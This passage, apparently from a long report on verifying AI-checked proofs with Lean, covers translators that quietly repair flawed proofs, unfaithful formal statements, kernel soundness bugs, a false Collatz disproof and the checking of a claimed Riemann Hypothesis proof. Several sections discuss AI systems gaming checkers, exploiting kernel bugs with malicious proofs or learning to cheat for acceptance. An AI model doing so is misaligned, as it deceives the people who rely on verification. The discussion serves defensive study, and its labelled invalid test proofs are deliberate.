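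Even a system that works fairly well can reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies fully correct. The tool marked 11 of these as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected 27% of the correct proofs.

### When the translator repairs the proof

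Of these results, only a step-by-step translation can show that an informal argument is valid, and only if the translator keeps any mistakes in the argument. A false step will not compile, so a model will tend to correct it if the goal is Lean code that compiles.

Gui and colleagues tested whether systems that translate proofs into Lean preserve errors and gaps. They changed one number or symbol in a proof, or deleted the justification for one step. For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16. A faithful translator would carry the false equation into Lean, where the error would show up, while one that restores 2x = 14 hides the error. Of the seven systems tested, the five that were provers or general-purpose models kept the changed number or symbol in an average of only 6.3% of classifiable outputs. *ProofBridge* (2025), a system built to translate proofs, kept 41.8%, and ProofFlow,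 another specialised system, kept 26.1%. When a justification was missing on miniF2F, the seven systems supplied their own in 57% to 86% of cases.

Most of these systems are small, and the prompts specified Lean that compiles, so a prompt to preserve errors might work better. Still, as Gui and colleagues put it, proving a theorem and translating a given proof are "distinct objectives". Some translators are openly designed to prove the theorem. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) rewrites informal proofs that are not rigorous, and for some number theory problems its prompt includes advice to ignore the original proof and check every case. That is sensible for producing formal proofs, but the result doesn't show whether the original proof was correct.

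Checking a proof in Lean can miss a flaw even when the translator renders every line faithfully. The last line of the converse argument is "Therefore, if n² is even, n is even." Suppose the system turns each line into a Lean statement and asks a prover to justify it from the preceding lines. The prover can justify the last line by proving the theorem from scratch or by citing Mathlib. Lean then accepts every line, and the developer labels the converse argument valid. Stronger provers make this problem worse because they can prove more theorems from scratch.

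The remedy is to limit how much a prover may do in one step. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this to produce training data for checkers of informal proofs. A model writes a Lean proof and a prose proof together, matching each small Lean step to one prose step, and may not cover several prose claims with one automated command. The limit has to allow the abridged proof, whose author left out a line of algebra, but stop a prover from replacing the converse argument. Someone therefore still has to choose how large a gap the software accepts, and to decide whether the Lean and the prose make the same argument.

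### How a formal statement can miss the theorem

If a formal statement differs from the intended theorem, a formal result about it can lead to the wrong label for every proof of that theorem. Small changes to the theorem on even squares show how.

| Formal statement | Problem |
|---|---|
| `(n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n` | None |
| `(n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) (h' : 4 ∣ n) : Even n` | Weaker: it covers only multiples of 4 |
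| `(n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) (h' : n ^ 2 < 0) : Even n` | Vacuous: no integer has a negative square |
| `(x : ℝ) (h : Even (x ^ 2)) : Even x` | Wrong objects: it is about real numbers |
| `(n : ℤ) : Even n` | False: the hypothesis is missing |

The version about real numbers is the easiest to overlook because it reads almost exactly like the correct one. Mathlib defines x as "even" if x = r + r for some r. Every real number satisfies this with r = x/2, including 3 and π. The theorem is therefore true but has nothing to do with the parity of integers, and Lean will accept a one-line proof that never uses the hypothesis about x².

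The missing hypothesis causes the opposite error. Lean can disprove the last version with n = 3. A developer who mistook this for a disproof of the theorem would mark every valid proof as invalid, including the full proof.

Similar errors occur in published benchmarks. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, there was a machine-checkable demonstration of an error, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses were contradictory. The variants overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate. In one problem, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the formal statement required that no smaller number be a period. But 0 trivially counts as a period, so no N could satisfy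 the condition, and the theorem was vacuous.

Many errors come from Lean's conventions for operations that mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with matrices. In the informal theorem, a nonempty set of n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity, so the Lean version is false.

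### Checking that a statement is faithful

The most direct check is for an expert to compare the formal statement with the informal one. For the benchmark in *MathAdv* (2026), a model drafted each formal statement and revised it until it compiled. A second model and a human expert then checked its meaning against the original, and another expert gave final approval. This care seems justified, since in *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the AI-drafted formal statements but only 15% of the formal proofs.

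Readers can also use test lemmas, short statements that should be provable if the definitions mean what the reader thinks. For the theorem on even squares, a good test lemma is "3 is not even". Lean can prove this for integers, but for real numbers it can prove that 3 is even, which exposes the error. Readers can test for vacuity by finding one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) automate a related idea in *The Faithfulness Gap*. A language model reads the informal theorem and proposes statements that should or should not follow from it, and the method then tries to derive them in Lean from the formal version. On their own benchmark, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful formalizations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones, while a language model used as a judge detected 63.3% of unfaithful ones.

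If a trusted formal version already exists, a developer can use Lean to try to prove that the new version is equivalent to it. But this test is much too easy to pass, because any two provable theorems are logically equivalent. For example, Lean can prove both "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", so each implies the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that more unrelated pairs pass as the prover gets stronger. Mohammad and Sheikh's method has a similar weakness, because a prover that can prove a true test statement directly can also derive it from any theorem.

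Li and colleagues therefore restrict how a proof of equivalence may turn one statement into the other. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or drop and add certain parts, but it may not prove the target from scratch. In the main test, their search program accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the 934 non-equivalent ones. When a language model wrote the proofs freely, it produced proofs of equivalence for about two in five non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts. An audit of those proofs rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs and raised the share of equivalent pairs accepted to 81.1%. But the test compares two formal statements, so it passes a translation that copies a mistake from the trusted version.

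### How often automatic translation goes wrong

Automated judges can make translation look far more reliable than it is. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an automated judge approved about 97% of two systems' translations, while human evaluators approved 60% to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between statements that compile and statements that are faithful, using 227 theorems from university textbooks. A statement counted as faithful if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest translators, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

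| Translator | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback and other tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

With tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 198 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 67 of them. Three human reviewers examined all 67, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 27% of the compiling statements were wrong. Feedback from Lean was the main reason the gap between compiling and faithful statements widened, because the model could clear an error message by changing what the theorem said. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only this feedback, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203, but the number judged faithful rose only from 45 to 127.

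The newest models appear to make far fewer translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected. They attributed the rejection to a translation error for only one of the 25 rejected statements from GPT-6 Astra and three of the 29 from Claude Opus 5.5. These results call for caution because Claude reviewed its own work, the textbooks are public, and nobody reviewed the accepted statements. The review process had also missed about one in six errors on rejections that humans had labelled.

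If these results hold, the judge is now a bigger source of error than the translator. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, but only 8% are when the translator gets 1% wrong. A judge that was good enough to audit last year's translators may therefore produce mostly false alarms on this year's if they make far fewer errors.

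### A shorter text for people to judge

No program can confirm that a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant, so people still have to judge that, but they have much less to read. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published 249 pages with ten mathematical results and Lean proofs of them. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, the release lists twelve main formal statements, so a reader checking the translation can start with those. The reader also has to check any definitions used in the statements that are not already in Mathlib.

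People disagree about these short texts too. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers scored the faulty matrix statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the 69 translations with human labels, which were hard cases that an automated judge had already rejected. The majority approved 12 of the 69, but Lean later confirmed errors in two of those 12, including a missing hypothesis without which the statement was false. On a random sample of another system's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91%.

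Disagreements about whether a statement is true are still easier to resolve than disagreements about gaps in a proof, because a counterexample that Lean can check, such as the one to the matrix statement, may settle the question.

### Whether informal proofs still need judges

Some researchers think developers should stop grading informal proofs altogether. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that people turn to AI judges because nobody can audit long arguments line by line, and that Lean solves this problem once an argument is formal. The hard part is writing a faithful formal statement. An AI agent can then look for a proof, and Lean's kernel can check it. Several judges can be "confidently wrong together", but Miranda holds that the kernel can't be confidently wrong, so a judge has to assess only the statement. The paper's main target is QEDBench, an expert-graded benchmark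 by Gonzalez and colleagues, which Miranda says didn't use Lean because of annotation costs.

Miranda is right about the work involved if the aim is to find out which theorems are true. The QEDBench experts spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof, whereas the benchmark has only 272 problems, and one formal statement would serve for every proof of the same problem. But Gonzalez and colleagues wanted to know which of more than 1,300 arguments worked, and formal proofs of the 272 theorems would not have shown this. They would have needed a faithful translation of each argument and someone to check that the translator had not fixed its errors, which could easily take longer than grading the original.

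Lean's limited coverage of mathematics was once a strong objection to relying on it, but is now a weaker one. Epoch AI reports results on ProofBench, a benchmark by the company Vals AI that pairs advanced undergraduate and graduate theorems with vetted Lean statements and scores models only by whether Lean accepts their proofs. OpenAI's ten results include work on sphere packing, group theory and quantum complexity, although OpenAI chose which results to publish. New definitions remain a weak point. Li and colleagues cite an expert review of one AI agent's formalisation that found the agent worse at choosing definitions than at filling in proofs. Miranda concedes that agents mostly fail to write adequate formal statements in VeriBench, the benchmark the post recommends instead. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is changing for textbook theorems, but they do not cover research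 mathematics.

The dispute mostly reflects different purposes. If an AI system claims to have proved a new theorem, a user can reasonably ask it for a Lean proof and have experts read the formal statement. The informal proof may then help people understand the result, but nobody has to rely on it to know that the theorem is true. A teacher usually knows already that the theorem in an exercise is true and wants to know whether the student's argument works, so a formal proof by someone else doesn't help. Nor does it help a referee who has to find the faulty step in a submitted paper, or a developer who wants to train a model to reason correctly in prose.

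Miranda's proposal therefore removes the need for some AI verifiers but does not provide a way to validate the rest. To measure how often a verifier accepts bad arguments for true theorems, a developer needs invalid arguments with known flaws, and cannot identify such arguments from a formal proof of the theorem.

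## Testing the formal checker itself

Formal checkers are software and can have bugs, so the labels a developer takes from them can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second checker both accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. In November, mathematicians used Lean's kernel and several other checkers to certify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read in full.

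### What a user has to trust

Anyone who accepts a Lean proof is trusting four things.

| Part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The logic | The rules and axioms could contradict each other, so that every statement has a proof |
| The kernel's code | The kernel could accept a step that the rules forbid |
| The surrounding software | Lean could display a success that the kernel never gave |
| The statement comparison | The theorem proved could differ from the theorem the user asked for |

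A contradiction in Lean's logic would be the worst failure, because False, a statement that should have no proof, would then be provable, and every other statement follows from it. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent as long as ordinary set theory stays consistent when they also assume that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. They can't remove this condition because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system this strong can prove its own consistency.

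Such results can also fall out of date. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean checker written in Lean, notes that a soundness proof from 2019 does not directly apply to the current version, Lean 4. One reason is a feature called nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The type is nested if its definition passes the new type to another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees.

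Nearly every major proof assistant has had at least one bug in its kernel's code. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the July case, mentions that Isabelle, another widely used system, has had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false proof.

The software around the kernel can fail even if the kernel is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that Lean 4.33.1 marked a tiny "proof" of the theorem as checked. The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in the first test release of version 4.34.

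How much a kernel bug matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious attempts to mislead the checker. Most kernel bugs are of little concern for an honest proof, because its author would have to trigger one by accident. If an AI system benefits from having its proofs accepted, a developer usually can't tell whether its attempts are honest, and should plan for malicious ones.

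### Searching for proofs of False

A checker that accepts a proof of False has a bug, so one way to test a checker is to try to write such a proof. Language models have made this search much easier. In 2026, Tristan Stérin reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

When a model searches a checker for bugs, finding none is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the remaining bugs may be too hard for the model to find. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted, so the bug added little risk.

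More serious bugs followed. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, published on 10 August (Lean, 2026), list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's, and a sixth change that may have fixed another. Two of the five could let an invalid proof pass even the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs, unless the user also ran a separate checker. The earlier search missed some of these bugs, unless all of them were introduced after Stérin's report.

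These counts don't show whether Lean or Rocq is more reliable, because they depend on how hard people looked for bugs. Finding many bugs can make a checker safer, since each one gets fixed.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number and halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It has been open for nearly a century.

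On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar also co-authored Candle, which checks proofs in a different logic and comes with a proof of its own correctness.

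Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof exploited a bug that let anyone prove False, and therefore any other statement. It did not identify a number that fails to reach 1.

The bug was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped certain arguments, so the kernel never checked whether they made sense. Lean's front end, which translates a user's text for the kernel, does check them, but the disproof contained a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel.

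Nanoda did check those arguments, but the old version had an unrelated bug that left a name in another kind of expression unverified. The disproof took an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, so both checkers missed the flaw.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's checker was fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

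On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. In its release notes, Lean (2026) advises anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The episode lasted only three days, partly because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention. The same trick could go unnoticed for much longer in a routine lemma among thousands of machine-written proofs, where nobody has reason to suspect it. A developer who uses such proofs as labels should recheck them after every soundness fix.

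### When a second checker helps

Using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times. In July, the two checkers did not share the same bug, but the false disproof still passed both.

If an honest proof triggers a bug in Lean's kernel one time in a million, and independently triggers a bug in nanoda equally often, both checkers will accept the same bad proof by accident only one time in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply to someone searching for a bad proof that both will accept. Their chance of success depends on whether they can find one bug in each checker and a way to combine them, as in the Collatz disproof.

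De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. The second kernel did make the attack harder. An outdated kernel is a particularly weak defence, though, because its bugs may already be public, and a model that can read bug reports doesn't have to find new ones.

Checkers can also share a bug. Lean4lean has its own code, but its handling of inductive types was ported from the official kernel, so it had the July bug too. Someone who counted Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean as three independent checkers would have overestimated their protection. Every Lean checker also implements the same logic, so if that logic were contradictory, they could all apply its rules correctly and still accept a proof of False.

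Disagreements between formal checkers are easier to resolve than disagreements between human graders. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them applies the fixed rules incorrectly, and someone can shrink the proof until the mistake is obvious, as it was in Gopinathan's short proof of False.

### Defences and their limits

Lean's recommended tool for suspicious proofs is called Comparator. Lean's documentation describes its inputs. The user writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and puts "sorry" where the proof should be. A separate solution file contains a theorem of the same name with a full proof. The user also lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then works as follows:

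1. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports both files to a plain format that lists every definition, statement and proof.
3. It checks that the statement in the solution, including the definitions it uses, matches the challenge.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It has the kernel recheck the exported proof, and can run nanoda as well.

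Without the matching step, a solution could define "prime" to mean "equal to 2" and pass by proving a theorem that looks impressive but is trivial. The user's challenge file relies only on definitions the user trusts, so Comparator would find the difference. Comparator can't check whether the challenge itself correctly expresses what the user meant.

The export matters because Lean is also a programming language. A proof file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, and a malicious one could interfere with the checking. An exported proof contains no programs to run. The user doesn't have to trust the software that exported the solution, because the checkers examine the exported file itself. But the challenge must be exported correctly, since a mistake there would change the statement to be proved.

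None of this stops a proof built to exploit a kernel bug, which is why the Collatz bug worked through Comparator. The sandbox is another possible weak point. According to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had yet independently tested the tool's resistance to malicious input.

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address both the kernel's code and the logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that each has a formal proof of its own soundness, based on set theory. If set theory is consistent, neither checker could accept a proof that relies on a contradiction in Lean's rules or on an exploit like the one in July.

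This is the strongest of the four defences, but it depends on a program to check the soundness proof, a compiler to translate the checker's code correctly, and hardware to run it as intended. The soundness proof also covers only the features it models, so a checker may have to refuse proofs that use anything else.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Redefined terms and extra axioms | A wrong challenge, flaws in the sandbox, kernel bugs |
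| Inert export | Programs that interfere with the check | Proofs that exploit a kernel bug |
| Several kernels | A bug in only one of them | Shared bugs, and proofs built to exploit one bug in each |
| Verified checkers | Errors in the checker's code and in Lean's logic | The compiler, the hardware, the consistency of set theory |

Running current versions of Comparator and nanoda on a proof of ordinary length takes little time for a developer collecting labels. Adding a verified checker makes sense if someone could gain from getting an invalid proof accepted.

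### Checking a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved this.

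He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The code also proves the analogous hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

At 13:55 UTC the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They applied four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Much of the evidence is in a public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which records the results up to 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement.

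The first criterion is that the formal statement is correct. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The condition on −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. Since it was in Mathlib before the proof appeared, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the theorem easier to prove.

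The second is that the code compiles. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored copy of the library. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Maier reports that one of these builds ran in a sandbox with no network access.

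The third is that the code proves the intended statement. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and Sutherland's version states the hypothesis and the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. Comparator and con-leche, which have separate code for matching statements, both matched Alpöge's theorems to those in the challenge. The proofs depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

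The last criterion, that the proof is valid, was difficult to check because of the proof's size. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimated that running Comparator on it would need roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Every compiled module | Accepted on 20 November |
| nanoda | Whole export | Accepted on 20 November, in 28 minutes |
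| con-leche | Whole export | Accepted on 20 November, in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Every compiled module | Accepted on 20 November, after reruns of five modules |
| con-ron | Whole export | Accepted by 21 November |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Whole export | Still running on the morning of 22 November |
| Comparator's kernel stage | Whole export | Still running on the morning of 22 November |

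Three of these checkers did not accept the whole proof at first. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it uses an inductive type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche supported it, and con-ron had also accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement. A script that recorded every result other than "accepted" as "invalid" would have mislabeled this proof, which all three checkers later accepted. A developer who takes labels from formal checkers should therefore record "declined" and "timed out" separately from "rejected".

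The Lean version also mattered. Alpöge's code compiles with version 4.33.1, which includes the repairs from July and August but still has the flaw that Trail of Bits found. A success message from that version alone would have been weak protection against a malicious proof. Nanoda's acceptance is better evidence because nanoda is a separate program, written in Rust, that worked from the export. Con-leche also worked from the export, and Sutherland's instructions build it with Lean 4.36.0, which came out after the flaw was fixed.

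### Checks that were unfinished at certification

The communities certified the proof before the standard procedure had finished. Comparator had compared the statements and checked the axioms, but its kernels were still checking the proof. Lean's default kernel and its stricter "paranoid" version were also still running on the export. These kernels use a single processor thread, while nanoda used 80. Maier reports that none of these runs had produced a result by the morning of 22 November, almost a day after the certification. None of the completed checks had rejected the proof.

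The joint statement nevertheless lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Someone other than Sutherland may have finished checking the export with the kernel, or the statement may refer to the kernel's acceptance of the compiled modules. In the second case, the statement would be slightly inaccurate, because compiled modules, unlike an export, can contain programs.

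The gap was small in practice. For the unfinished runs to reveal an invalid proof, it would have had to deceive Lean's kernel on every module, then nanoda, con-leche and con-ron on the export. Two of those three checkers have soundness proofs. Maier also describes a further result that does have a complete Comparator run. It combines Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than

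e^γ n log log n,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. A complete proof of this inequality by that route has to contain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so the run should have rechecked it. It may have used a different selection of kernels from the unfinished one, though.

Even so, the order of events sets an awkward precedent. The unfinished runs were part of the procedure that Lean's documentation recommends for proofs that may be dishonest, and waiting for them would have taken a few days at most. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, had said he was waiting for the Comparator run. Sutherland was less worried and told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

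Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard for those parts. Lean is designed to be safe even when only the kernel checks a proof. But the July disproof also avoided the front end, which would have caught its malformed argument.

### What people still had to judge

People still had to decide whether Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis matches what number theorists mean by it. The definition is two lines long, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on other definitions. Community members read these definitions by hand.

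Robin's inequality is a useful cross-check. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that it is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and it involves only divisors, logarithms and two constants. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis were accidentally too weak, it probably would not have implied the inequality. A reader who doubts the definition of the zeta function can instead check the statement about divisors, which is much harder to get wrong.

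People also had to describe the result accurately. Alpöge's theorem on Dirichlet L-functions is a form of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but many mathematicians use that name for a claim about broader families of functions, which his code does not prove.

No checker could explain why the theorem is true. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an earlier, smaller case in which a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a proof by the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. Scholze, however, understood his own proof.

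Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, soon released a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Lean proof certifies only the theorem, so people still need to check Rubinstein's draft and any later write-up, and an AI verifier could reasonably help.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. On 22 November, its website still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, calls the result "an announcement of historic significance" but says that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute had not decided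 whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and would not make any award until formal verification was complete. As of December 2026, no journal had published a full, human-readable account of the proof.

Other mathematicians seemed to regret the proof's form more than they doubted the proof. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but found a proof produced by AI "slightly unsatisfying". Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester was more surprised by the reported length of a prose version, over 250,000 pages, than by the claim itself. Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure.

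The institute's rules and the Lean communities' criteria serve different purposes. Two years of scrutiny can show whether other mathematicians understand an argument and can use it. The formal checks are already stronger evidence that the theorem is true than a referee's approval of a long conventional proof would be.

### A bet on a flawed proof

Two specialists disagree about how long a false Lean proof could escape detection. In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher with a background in computer security bet $256 against a Lean programmer at the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

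- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the Lean community's forum.
- It is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug in Lean.
- At least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers the flaw.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

Both expect people to find more soundness bugs in Lean and some AI system to exploit one. They disagree about whether experts would notice in time. The researcher argues that models trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts will learn to cheat, and will get better at it faster than reviewers get better at catching them. On this view, the Collatz disproof was an easy case because anyone who examined it could see the cheating.

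The programmer replies that an exploit is brittle because, although it might get past the kernel, it also has to look normal in every other way reviewers can inspect the proof. For example, writing the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean code would immediately produce an error. Exploits also tend to need unusual commands, which a text search can find. Because an exported proof can't run any programs, reviewers can examine it safely for as long as they like.

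These are good reasons to expect experts to find an exploit eventually, but weaker reasons to expect them to find it within 48 hours, especially if it is somewhere in millions of lines of machine-written code. The programmer concedes that a small exploit in a very large proof is worrying, and that the case against the bet barely addresses subtly wrong statements. Checking the proof with additional kernels would not catch those statements.

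The Riemann Hypothesis proof is the kind of proof the bet is about, although its statement was already in Mathlib. The communities certified it in about a day, and a flaw would have to survive twice that long for the researcher to win. If the proof's Comparator run finished successfully and somebody found a flaw now, the researcher would have a strong claim to the money. No checker had rejected the proof as of 22 November, and the bet runs until September 2027.

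## Testing with proofs whose status is known in advance

The simplest way to get invalid proofs with undisputed flaws is to write them. When a developer changes a settled theorem or proof in a controlled way, the change determines the correct verdict, and a counterexample or short calculation can confirm it.

### Four test proofs from one theorem

The theorem that n is even if n² is even can supply a test proof of each main kind.

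The theorem can be changed to the false statement "if 4 divides n², then 4 divides n", with the following invalid proof. Suppose 4 does not divide n. Then n = 4k + r, where r is 1, 2 or 3, so n² = 4(4k² + 2kr) + r². Since 4 does not divide r, it does not divide r² either, so 4 does not divide n².

The following proof contains a planted error. Suppose n is odd. Then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so n² = 4k² + 1 = 2(2k²) + 1, which is odd. An odd number therefore never has an even square, so if n² is even, n is even.

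The following argument proves a different theorem. Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k for some integer k, so n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is even. Therefore, if n is even, n² is even.

This proof takes an unfamiliar route to show that if n² is even, then the integer n is even. One of the consecutive integers n − 1 and n is even, so n(n − 1) is even. We can write n = n² − n(n − 1). If n² is even, then n is the difference of two even numbers, so n is even.

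| Test proof | Right verdict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Incorrect | For n = 2, 4 divides n² but not n |
| Planted error | Incorrect | For k = 1, (2k + 1)² is 9 but 4k² + 1 is 5 |
| Different theorem | Incorrect as an answer to the question | Its last line states the converse |
| Unfamiliar route | Correct | Each step is a basic fact that Lean can check |

The proof of a different theorem is the converse argument with a last sentence that correctly states what was proved. It contains no false step, so a verifier can reject it only by comparing it with the question. The proof by an unfamiliar route never mentions odd numbers, so a verifier that looks for the steps of the full proof will not find them.

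The planted error carries through to the next expression, 2(2k²) + 1. If the original 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 were still there, the line would contradict itself, and a verifier could detect the mismatch without being able to square 2k + 1.

Some graders would treat this planted error as a minor slip, because it can be fixed in one line. A developer who wants a clearly serious flaw can replace the algebra with the claim that a product is odd unless both factors are even. This claim is false, since 2 × 3 = 6, and the argument would depend entirely on it.

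### Paired tests

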